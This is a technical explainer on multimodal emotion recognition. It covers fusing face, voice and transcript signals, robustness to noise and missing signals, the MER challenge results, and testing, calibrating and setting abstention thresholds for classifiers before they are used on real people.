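Adding a second signal does not help when both signals point to the same wrong emotion. Suppose an angry customer stays polite, smiling and speaking warmly, and the face and voice classifiers each assign a probability of 80% to happiness and 20% to anger. Averaging the two leaves happiness at 80%. Multiplying them, which treats the signals as independent evidence, raises the wrong answer to 94% (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04)).

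Speaking also makes the face harder to read, because it opens the mouth and stretches the lips. The face is therefore clearest when the person is silent and there is no voice to analyze.

### Three ways to combine signals

Decision-level fusion runs a separate classifier on each signal and averages their probabilities:

p = w × p_face + (1 − w) × p_voice.

If the camera fails, the software can set w, the weight given to the face, to zero. But this method combines only the final probabilities, so it cannot learn that a smile means something different when the voice is harsh.

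In *Solution to the 10th ABAW Expression Recognition Challenge*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried several fixed weightings of face and voice on Aff-Wild2, the successor to the Aff-Wild collection of online videos. F1 was 0.437 for the face alone, 0.315 for the voice alone, 0.443 with equal weights and 0.444 with 70% of the weight on the face. They conclude that equal weighting hurts performance, but a difference of 0.001 is too small to support that.

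Feature-level fusion joins the features before classifying them. In the simplest version, 512 numbers for the face and 1,024 for the voice become one list of 1,536. Lian, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *MER 2024*, use a version that weights the signals. Their network converts each signal's features to a vector h of the same length, scores each signal, and turns the scores into weights α that sum to 1:

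z = α_face h_face + α_voice h_voice + α_words h_words.

Scores of 2 for the voice, 1 for the face and 0 for the words give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The weights can change from clip to clip, so the network can learn to rely less on the voice when it is noisy, provided its training data include noisy voices.

Cross-attention compares the signals moment by moment, which helps when a laugh starts slightly after a smile. In Yu and colleagues' network, each moment of the face supplies a query Q, and each moment of the voice supplies a key K and a value V. The formula is the one ORSANet uses for landmarks, and here it lets a smiling frame draw on the sound of the laugh. A second branch works in the other direction. A learned gate G, between 0 and 1, then mixes the face's own features with those drawn from the voice:

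F = G × H_face + (1 − G) × H_from voice.

More elaborate fusion is not reliably better. Ferreira, Gris and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features*, combined podcast speech with transcripts in four ways. Joining the averaged features gave a macro-F1 of 0.388, which beat a transformer (0.364) and a cross-attention design (0.383). Only a network that combined cross-attention with graph attention did better, at 0.401. MEDUSA also gained from combining speech and text before the final step. The stage at which signals are combined can therefore matter, but the simple version is worth trying first.

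### A happy face and an angry voice

Suppose a woman tells a joke beside a busy road. Her face looks happy, but the traffic noise makes the classifier label her voice as angry.

| | Happy | Angry | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy voice | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Combined, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Combined, weighted by reliability | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.175 |

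With equal weights, the answer is "angry". If the software estimates a reliability of 0.9 for the face and 0.3 for the voice, dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Happiness then gets 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.55, and the answer becomes "happy". In this example, the answer changes once the face has more than about 54% of the weight.

A classifier's confidence is a poor estimate of its reliability. Here the voice classifier is more confident despite the noise, so weighting by confidence would keep the mistake. A safer method is to test each classifier on labelled clips at several levels of noise and blur, then weight it by its accuracy at the level measured in the new recording. Even a perfect estimate of signal quality would not show whether an expression is sincere, and if the woman is smiling to hide her anger, equal weights gave the right answer.

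Networks can also learn the weights. *Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features* (Kim and Riggan, 2026) adds a small network that gives each signal a quality q between 0 and 1 and multiplies its features by q. The network learns q from the errors in predicted valence and arousal, so it needs no quality labels. Estimating quality from the size of the feature vector, without learning, did no better than using no weights.

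*AV-FLARE* (2026) estimates the reliability of each signal frame by frame. It reports 90.8% accuracy on the acted dialogues of IEMOCAP but leaves tests with controlled noise to future work, so that score does not show whether the reliability weights help with damaged recordings.

### Training with one signal removed

A network trained only on complete clips can come to depend on having every signal. To prevent this, developers use modality dropout, which blanks out one signal in randomly chosen training clips. When Yu and colleagues hid the face in 10% of cases, F1 rose from 0.476 to 0.503, but hiding it in 20% lowered F1 to 0.473. They chose the rate on the same validation videos they used for the reported scores, and they did not separately score clips without a visible face, so some of the gain may come from less overfitting rather than better use of the voice.

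Cross-attention can also fail when the face is missing, because the formula divides zero by zero if the software masks every frame. Yu and colleagues' network detects this case, sets the output of that step to zero and continues with the voice features.

Kim and Riggan blank out a signal of quality q with probability 0.4 − 0.35q, so they blank out unreliable signals more often. A voice with a quality of 0.2 is blanked out 33% of the time, and a face with a quality of 0.9 about 9% of the time. The table shows their average CCC for valence and arousal on Aff-Wild2 with three different video networks.

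| Video network | Training | Both signals | Face only | Voice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViViT | Ordinary | 0.288 | 0.233 | 0.010 |
| | Fixed dropout | 0.296 | 0.271 | 0.019 |
| | Quality weights and dropout | 0.308 | 0.284 | 0.032 |
| VideoMAE | Ordinary | 0.373 | 0.257 | 0.021 |
| | Fixed dropout | 0.382 | 0.334 | 0.030 |
| | Quality weights and dropout | 0.394 | 0.356 | 0.052 |
| I3D | Ordinary | 0.242 | 0.069 | 0.021 |
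| | Fixed dropout | 0.278 | 0.167 | 0.119 |
| | Quality weights and dropout | 0.286 | 0.188 | 0.175 |

When the voice is missing, VideoMAE loses 31% of its score with ordinary training, but only 10% with quality weights and dropout. Fixed dropout, which is simpler, provides most of that improvement.

None of the methods works well without the face. Kim and Riggan's method loses 39% to 90% when the face is missing. Their summary gives a loss of 7.5% to 34.4% "when one modality is missing", but that range is for a missing voice. The test also replaces the missing signal with zeros, which are easier to handle than noise because a network is unlikely to treat them as signs of emotion.

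Some methods reconstruct the missing signal instead. During training, a network receives complete clips with the voice hidden and learns to predict the voice features from the face. In use, the predicted features replace the missing ones. Kim and Riggan mention several such methods but chose weighting.

Reconstructing a damaged voice from the face and words cannot add information about the emotion in a particular clip, because the predicted voice depends only on those signals. It may still help a classifier that needs a complete input. But the classifier may then count the same evidence twice, because a network given a polite smile will probably predict a cheerful voice. A fair test would compare a classifier that uses the reconstructed voice with one trained on the face and words alone.

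### The MER noise tracks

The MER (Multimodal Emotion Recognition) challenge series tested classifiers on damaged video in its first two years. *MER 2023* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first noise track. The clips in both years came mainly from films and television series.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test clips | 412 | 1,170 |
| Damage to the sound | Background noise | Other people's speech, at an SNR of 5 to 10 dB |
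| Damage to the picture | Blur | Resolution divided by 1, 2 or 4, then enlarged again |
| Measure | Weighted F1 minus a quarter of the squared valence error | Weighted F1 |
| Best baseline | 0.41 | 79.6% |
| Winner | 0.685 | 85.3% |

In 2023 the baseline scored 0.56 on the track without added noise and 0.41 on the noise track, while the winning team scored 0.70 and 0.68. The two tracks used different clips, but the results suggest that good training can prevent most of the loss at this level of damage.

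The 2024 baselines show more clearly what each signal contributes. The organisers split 2,339 labelled clips equally between a clean set and a set with added noise. The table gives weighted F1 for the best features of each signal.

| Signals used | Clean set | Noisy set |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 83.4% | 73.2% |
| Face | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Words | 56.6% | 52.0% |
| Voice and words | 84.1% | 74.7% |
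| Face and words | 77.3% | 72.0% |
| Voice and face | 84.1% | 78.1% |
| All three | 86.7% | 79.5% |

Adding the face to the voice gained less than one point on the clean clips and almost five on the noisy ones. This is good evidence that a second signal can make up for some of the damage to the first, although the full system still lost seven points.

The damage was fairly mild, since dividing the resolution by 1 leaves the picture unchanged. The organisers also left out music and sounds such as thunder, which might change the emotion a clip conveys. They picked clips on which the previous year's systems tended to agree, and kept only those where at least four of five annotators chose the same label. The scores therefore measure how well these systems recognise clear, acted emotion, and probably overstate how well they would handle faint spontaneous expressions.

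In *SZTU-CMU at MER2024*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the system that won the 2024 track. They used Emotion-LLaMA, a large model that accepts video, sound and text, to label 20,000 unlabelled clips, then trained a small fusion network on these and the 5,030 clips with human labels. In one experiment, using all of the data instead of 20% raised the score from 79.9% to 83.9%. The organisers had hidden the test clips among the unlabelled ones, so the network may have trained on some test clips with labels guessed by Emotion-LLaMA.

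The choice of fusion method mattered less. Simple attention scored 83.5%, and the winning mixture of attention and convolution scored 85.3%. Cheng and colleagues also tried making the features of the three signals more alike before combining them, but this cut the score from 79.7% to 70.7%. This makes sense because a second signal helps by adding information the first one lacks.

The series then dropped the noise track. *MER 2025* (Lian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had tracks for basic emotions, finer emotion words, written descriptions of emotion, and personality. *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has tracks for listeners' emotions, finer emotion words, people's preferences between descriptions, and brain signals. Neither edition shows whether newer systems handle noise and blur better.

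Fusion can also fail when the voice belongs to someone other than the person shown. The 574 test clips in the 2026 listener track show one person's face while somebody else speaks, but in the training clips the face and voice belong to the same person. In cross-validation on the training data, combining all three signals raised weighted F1 from 65.3% for the face alone to 80.9%. On the listener clips, it lowered the score from 58.9% to 57.4%. Estimating noise would not prevent this, because the voice may be clear, so the software has to check whose voice it is.

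### General-purpose models with missing signals

Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, tested seven general-purpose multimodal models on 2,000 clips in seven conditions, from complete video to a damaged face without sound. None of the models had special training for the task, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Flash, had an overall F1 of 46.6%, though stronger models have come out since. Removing the sound from clips that lacked only facial details lowered Gemini's weighted F1 from 49.8% to 37.3%. Jia and colleagues take this as evidence that sound compensates for a damaged face.

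Other results from the same test do not fit that explanation. When the face was more heavily damaged, six of the seven models scored higher without sound than with it. GPT-5 mini scored 24.1% on complete clips and 48.8% on clips with no picture. The conditions appear to use different clips, so some conditions may have easier clips than others. Testing each kind of damage on the same clips would show how much each signal contributes.

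### What transcripts add and when they mislead

Transcripts raise scores on spontaneous speech. In *Advancing Emotion Recognition via Ensemble Learning*, Shi, Mi and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.385 for their best voice model on MSP-Podcast and 0.412 after adding text. Ferreira and colleagues' best voice model rose from 0.366 to 0.388 with simple fusion. In *ABHINAYA*, the same speech language model scored 0.354 when trained with transcripts and 0.339 when trained without them.

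Words help most with the rarest emotions. The table compares two models from *ABHINAYA*, the best voice model and a language model trained on transcripts, on equal numbers of validation clips for each emotion.

| F1 | Voice | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Contempt | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Disgust | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Surprise | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Anger | 0.51 | 0.37 |
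| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Happiness | 0.63 | 0.43 |

A majority vote among five models (two using voice, two using words and one using both) had a macro-F1 of 0.423, compared with 0.377 for the best single model.

It is debatable whether using transcripts counts as recognising emotion from speech. One argument that it does is that people express feelings in words, and the annotators heard those words when they chose the labels. A caller who says "I'm scared" in a flat voice has still given useful information.

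A classifier that receives transcripts may end up doing sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, and ignore how the person speaks. For example, a podcast guest might calmly describe a car crash from years ago, and the classifier could label the clip as fear because of the words. In the *ABHINAYA* experiments, a language model that received only transcripts and had no training on the task scored 0.328, close to the 0.344 of a WavLM model trained on the voices. A system can therefore score nearly as well on this benchmark without using the audio. Combined systems may still use the voice, but the benchmark score alone can't show whether they do. Developers should report the transcript-only score next to the combined score, and test separately on clips where the words and the tone disagree.

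Transcripts also fail when speech recognition fails. The clips in MSP-Podcast passed its noise filters and are easy to transcribe, so the gains above are probably close to the best case. Shi, Mi and colleagues ran the transcripts through an automatic grammar checker, which raised macro-F1 for text alone by only 0.005. A grammar checker can repair a garbled sentence but cannot recover a word that the recogniser missed. Shi, Mi and colleagues did not measure how the benefit of text changes as recognition errors increase, as Whisper's errors did in the earlier tests with background voices.

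When a recording is noisy, a transcript made from it helps less than a camera, because the same noise damages both the voice and the words. On the noisy clips of MER 2024, adding words to the voice gained 1.5 points, less than a third of the gain from adding the face. A builder who has only a microphone should lower the transcript's weight when the speech recogniser's confidence is low, and use labelled noisy clips to find the point at which the words stop helping.

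## Testing a classifier before it is used on real people

A classifier's published score was measured on other people, in other rooms and usually with other equipment, so the builder has to test it on recordings from the particular clinic, shop or call centre before anyone relies on it there. The order of the steps matters because an unclear label at the start makes every later result unreliable.

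### State what the label means and where the system will run

One written sentence is enough for this step, such as "The system estimates from telephone speech on the complaints line whether most listeners would call a caller angry." This specifies who supplies the labels (listeners, not the callers) and which recordings belong in the test. A clinic that tests against patients' own reports would need a sentence that names the patients as the source of the labels.

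Researchers often don't test a classifier on speech like that of the people it is meant for. *Unrequited Emotions*, a review by Wong, Talat and colleagues (April 2026), compared the stated purposes of 88 papers on speech emotion recognition with the data they used. Sixteen papers gave healthcare as a purpose, almost always mental health. Three of these relied only on recordings the researchers had collected themselves, and two used SUSAS, which includes speech under real stress. The other 11 tested their classifiers on speech that was almost entirely acted.

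The most common purpose in the papers was to make voice assistants and similar systems respond better to people, yet none of the six most popular datasets was built for that. IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted dialogues, appeared in 41% of the papers. Sixteen papers used only IEMOCAP, and just two of those mentioned entertainment, the application that Wong and colleagues think it suits best.

A score on IEMOCAP is poor evidence for what a paper's introduction claims about patients, although using a shared dataset makes methods easier to compare, a point made in the review. The review's percentages are approximate because they come from a random sample of papers, and one person classified most of them.

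### Collect spontaneous recordings from that setting

The core of the test set should be a random sample of ordinary use, including the dull and badly recorded parts. Wong and colleagues suggest using a simulation if recording real customers would invade their privacy. Volunteers talk to what they think is a working system while a hidden person controls it. The FAU Aibo recordings were made in much the same way, with children talking to a robot dog.

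Rare emotions determine how many clips the builder has to collect. If 4% of clips are angry, a random sample needs about 2,500 clips to include 100 angry ones. Even then, a measured recall of 50% for anger has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The builder can search for extra angry clips to measure recall more precisely, but should keep them separate from the random sample, because only that sample shows how common anger is.

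### Keep people and recording sessions out of training

The official split of DFEW, the collection of film clips, allows the same actor and the same film to appear in both the training and test data. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, measured how much this overlap raises scores. They made one new split that kept each actor in only one of the two sets, using software to group similar faces, and another that did the same for films. They retrained six classifiers on each new split.

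All six classifiers lost accuracy, by 2.3 to 3.0 points when the test actors were new and by 3.8 to 4.8 points when the films were new. The best classifier fell from 76.0% to 73.0% with new actors and to 71.2% with new films. The ranking stayed the same, so the leak mainly affects how well a buyer can predict accuracy and matters less for choosing between models.

A new film changes the lighting, camera and acting style as well as most of the faces, which probably explains the larger loss of accuracy. Developers who plan to sell a classifier to new clinics should therefore keep all of one clinic's data out of training and test on it, because new patients from a clinic already in the training data would be too easy a test.

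### Measure human agreement on the same clips

Several annotators should label each test clip so that the builder can see how well a person does the same task. Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*, suggest using the average performance of individual annotators as the pass mark for a classifier.

To find out how well people agree on the labels, the builder compares each annotator with the majority of the others, using the same measure as for the classifier. The annotator's own vote must not count towards that majority, because it could decide a close result in their favour. Suppose a classifier has a macro-F1 of 0.45. If people score 0.50 against one another, the classifier is close to the limit that these labels allow, but if they score 0.80, it is missing cues that people can see or hear.

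### The four-cell test

Testing one classifier on four sets of clips shows how much accuracy it loses because of behaviour and how much because of capture conditions. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Clean | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Posed | 80% | 70% |
| Spontaneous | 55% | 35% |

- **Loss due to behaviour:** 80 − 55 = 25 points, with clean recordings in both cases.
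- **Loss due to capture:** 80 − 70 = 10 points, with posed behaviour in both cases.
- **Interaction:** If the two losses simply added up, accuracy on damaged spontaneous clips would be 80 − 25 − 10 = 45%. It is 35%, so the combination costs another 10 points.

In this example, a better camera or microphone would raise accuracy on spontaneous clips by up to 20 points, twice the gain estimated from posed clips, but to no more than 55%. Raising accuracy further would require better training data or labels.

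For a fair comparison, the four sets should differ only in whether the clips are posed or spontaneous and whether they are clean or damaged. Each set should include the same people and the same number of clips for each emotion, and the builder should apply the same damage to posed and spontaneous clips. Annotators should label both kinds, because if the posed clips are labelled with the emotion the actor was told to show, part of the accuracy loss attributed to spontaneous behaviour will come from the change in what the label means. For faces, the builder can start from Extended DISFA, or in a new setting, ask some participants to pose the emotions at the end of the session.

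Interactions are hard to measure with precision because the errors of all four cells add up. With 400 independent clips in each cell, the 10-point interaction above would have a margin of error of about 9 points. Using the same clips in clean and damaged form usually narrows that margin.

The size of the interaction also depends on whether the loss is measured in percentage points or as a share of clean accuracy. If accuracy on damaged spontaneous clips were 48%, damage would lower accuracy by only 7 points for spontaneous clips and 10 for posed ones, but the classifier would keep about 87% of its clean accuracy on both. If the classifier were already guessing on clean spontaneous clips, damage could hardly lower its score, so a small drop would not show that it is robust.

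### Increase the damage step by step

Testing on a single set of damaged images or recordings shows accuracy at only one level of damage. The builder also has to test several levels of each kind of damage to find where accuracy starts to fall sharply.

For speech, *ROBUSER* (Petrogianni, Kapelonis and colleagues, 2024) presents a standard, open-source way to do this. It covers background noise and signal distortion, each at varying levels, and works with any speech dataset. Behavioral Signal Technologies' code, also called *ROBUSER*, offers six kinds of damage. The table uses the example settings from the code's instructions, but users choose their own levels.

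| Damage | What it imitates | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Steady hiss | SNR of 10 dB |
| Recorded sounds | Background events, from a collection of environmental sounds | SNR of 10 dB |
| Impulse response | Echo in a room | Echo takes 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to fade by 60 dB |
| Compression | A poor connection or a small file | Bit rate of 16 |
| Clipping | A voice too loud for the microphone | Percentile threshold of 20 |
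| Gain transition | A change in volume during the clip | −40 to −20 dB |

The software logs which noise or echo it added to each clip, so builders can trace a failure to a particular sound. Its scoring script supports only the acted IEMOCAP dialogues, but the script that adds noise and echo accepts any folder of recordings. Builders can therefore run it on their own spontaneous clips and calculate the scores themselves.

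Damaging a test clip can also change its correct label. Adding laughter or crying to a recording may alter the emotion people hear in it, and so may changing its pitch or speed, as Derington and colleagues point out. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023), a thesis, separates noises that leave listeners' judgements unchanged from noises that alter them, and warns that choosing one kind or the other can lead to different conclusions about robustness. Annotators should relabel a sample of the damaged clips at each level of damage. If their labels no longer match the original ones, a lower score doesn't show that the classifier is at fault.

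### Why a weak classifier can look robust

A common summary of such a test is the accuracy retained:

accuracy retained = accuracy on damaged clips / accuracy on clean clips.

The next table, also invented, compares three classifiers on equal numbers of four emotions.

| Invented example | Clean | Mild | Medium | Severe | Retained at severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% |
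| Weak classifier | 50% | 45% | 40% | 35% | 70% |
| Always "neutral" | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |

The strong classifier is the most accurate at every noise level, but it retains the smallest share of its accuracy as noise increases. A program that ignores its input gets a perfect retention score because noise doesn't change its output.

Robuser calculates two measures that differ in this way. Corruption error, which first became popular for images, adds up a classifier's error rates over all levels of damage and divides the total by that of a baseline classifier. Relative corruption error does the same, but first subtracts each classifier's error rate on clean data from its error rate at each level. With the weak classifier as the baseline, the strong one has a corruption error of 150 / 180, or 0.83, which correctly shows that it makes fewer mistakes. Its relative corruption error is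 60 / 30, or 2, which makes it look twice as fragile.

*MERBench* (2024) trained models on clean speech and tested them with noise at 15, 10 and 5 dB. The hand-designed eGeMAPS features lost the least accuracy but performed relatively poorly overall. Features that did well on clean speech mostly did well in noise too. One exception was the large version of Whisper, which did worse than HuBERT on clean speech but better in noise. Anyone choosing between the two from clean speech alone would have picked the wrong one for a noisy place.

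A limit on the absolute drop has the same weakness, because a model that is already poor on clean speech can pass. In audEERING's *Robustness background noise*, a valence model passes a test if noise lowers its CCC by no more than 0.05. The model lost an average of 0.03 with background voices, which was a pass, and 0.08 on IEMOCAP with coughing, which was a fail. Overall it passed 10 of 24 tests. But a model with a CCC of 0.04 on clean speech could lose all of it and still pass. The builder should set a minimum score on damaged data and treat the drop as extra information.

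### Report each emotion and each group

A single accuracy figure can leave out a lot about a classifier's performance. Yeung and colleagues calculated four kinds of accuracy from the same SenseVoice answers on the 65 utterances from the spine clinic, and got 24.6%, 61.5%, 87.2% and 92.5%. The highest figure gives the rare emotions extra weight but, like the 87.2%, includes credit for emotions correctly left out. A table showing how often each true emotion received each answer would let a buyer calculate any of these scores and immediately see that the system never detected anger.

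SenseVoice classified 71% of the relatives' utterances correctly and 52% of the patients'. Of the patients' 31 utterances, 16 (also 52%) were neutral, so the system did no better than always answering "neutral" for the people the clinic cares about most. Part of the gap between the two groups is because relatives were neutral more often, and the groups are too small for firm conclusions.

Derington and colleagues include tests that compare a model's results across groups of speakers. They treat a failed test as a sign that the model is probably unfair to a group, but they don't treat a pass as proof that it is fair. When clips have no emotion labels, the tests compare how often the model gives each answer for each group. A difference could reflect real emotions, since one group may have more reason to be angry, so labelled clips are much better evidence.

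Comparisons of accuracy between groups are unreliable when the groups are small. With 100 independent clips from each of two groups and an accuracy near 50%, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The comparison is even less reliable if a group's 100 clips come from only five people, because those five may be unusual.

### How class frequency changes what an answer is worth

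Recall and precision describe different risks, and only precision tells a user how far to trust an answer. If π is the share of clips that are happy, precision is

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

The false-positive rate is the share of clips without an emotion that the classifier labels as showing that emotion. In *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions*, AFFDEX had a recall of 94% for happiness and a false-positive rate of 42.5%. The table applies those two figures to 1,000 clips.

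| Share of happy clips | Happy clips found | Other clips called happy | "Happy" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 of 500 | 213 of 500 | 69% |
| 20% | 188 of 200 | 340 of 800 | 36% |
| 5% | 47 of 50 | 404 of 950 | 10% |

Every row uses the same detector. When 20% of the clips are happy, as in the original test, about one in three "happy" answers is right. When 5% are happy, one in ten is right. For half of the answers to be right at that share, with the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 5%.

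The 10% figure illustrates the arithmetic and may be too pessimistic for AFFDEX. Its false alarms came from emotional faces, many of them perhaps smiling. In a shop or a classroom, most of the other faces would be neutral, which should cause fewer false alarms. Finding the actual rate requires a random sample from that setting.

### Decide when the system should decline to answer

A system that can decline to answer needs a confidence threshold, which depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with passing the clip to a person. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below one in five. If its confidence scores are accurate, that means answering only when confidence is above 80%.

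A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Suppose that 60 answers have a confidence of 90% and 45 of them (75%) are right, while 40 answers have a confidence of 60% and 22 of them (55%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

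Distribution shift makes calibration worse, often without visible warning. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) fine-tuned an image network on FERPlus faces, then damaged the test images at five levels of severity. At the most severe level, accuracy fell from 85% to 61% and the calibration error rose to 0.27. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the network's average confidence was still close to 88%, so a rule requiring 80% confidence would have accepted many wrong answers.

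Temperature scaling is the usual correction. It divides a network's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities, and the builder chooses T using held-out clips. If there are two emotions and their scores differ by 3, the confidence is 95%. Setting T = 2 lowers it to 82% without changing the chosen emotion. In the test by Inoshita and Ueno, temperature scaling reduced the error on the most damaged images to 0.15, slightly better than the 0.17 from combining five networks, which takes five times as much computation to run. An error of 0.15 is still large for a rule that depends on an 80% threshold.

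Inoshita and Ueno also wanted the system to treat ambiguous faces differently from damaged images. They measured how uncertain each of the five networks' predictions was and how much the predictions differed. If two networks both give fear and surprise 50% each, the face itself is probably ambiguous, and the system can report both emotions. If one network gives fear 100% and the other gives surprise 100%, the average is still 50:50, but the difference between them suggests an unfamiliar image, which the system should reject.

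The rule separated damaged images from ambiguous undamaged faces poorly. With a threshold that rejected 70% of the damaged images, it kept 18% of the ambiguous faces, compared with 9.8% for a rule using one network's confidence. Rejecting images at random would have kept 30%. The rule also gave little warning when the networks were tested on RAF-DB, where accuracy fell by about 14 points to about 71%. Inoshita and Ueno regard this as a sensible tolerance of a mild change, but a user would surely want to know about a loss that large. On faces with a covered centre, disagreement between networks detected the damage less well than simple confidence did.

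If the goal is only to avoid mistakes, few signals work better than the classifier's confidence. It worked better than disagreement in that study. In *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026), it also worked better than a measure of how widely the predictions spread, although the model was overconfident, with a calibration error of about 0.20. Wang and colleagues improved on confidence by combining four signals, including image quality and how much the classifier's answer changed between parts of the clip.

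| Share of clips answered | Errors among answers, confidence only | Errors among answers, four signals |
|---|---|---|
| DFEW, 90% | 24.5% | 22.9% |
| DFEW, 80% | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| FERV39k, 90% | 45.5% | 44.0% |
| FERV39k, 80% | 42.8% | 40.8% |

When the system answered every DFEW clip, 28% of its answers were wrong. Declining to answer a fifth of the clips removed a useful share of those mistakes. On the harder FERV39k collection, two in five answers were still wrong after the system declined the same share of clips. When Wang and colleagues moved the classifier from DFEW to FERV39k without retraining it, its calibration error rose from 0.036 to 0.148.

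*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds a similar weakness outside emotion recognition, including in cancer images from a new hospital system. As the test data differed more from the training data, the classifier became worse at declining to answer the hard cases. The builder should therefore choose the confidence threshold for answering using labelled recordings from the real setting, with the damage that occurs there, and add checks that do not depend on the classifier's confidence, such as a minimum face size or signal-to-noise ratio.

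The system should also report how often it gives no answer for each emotion and each group. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, this happened most often with disgust and fear, the emotions on which annotators agreed least. If a clinic used such a system to find frightened patients, the system's error rate could fall because it had stopped giving answers for those patients.
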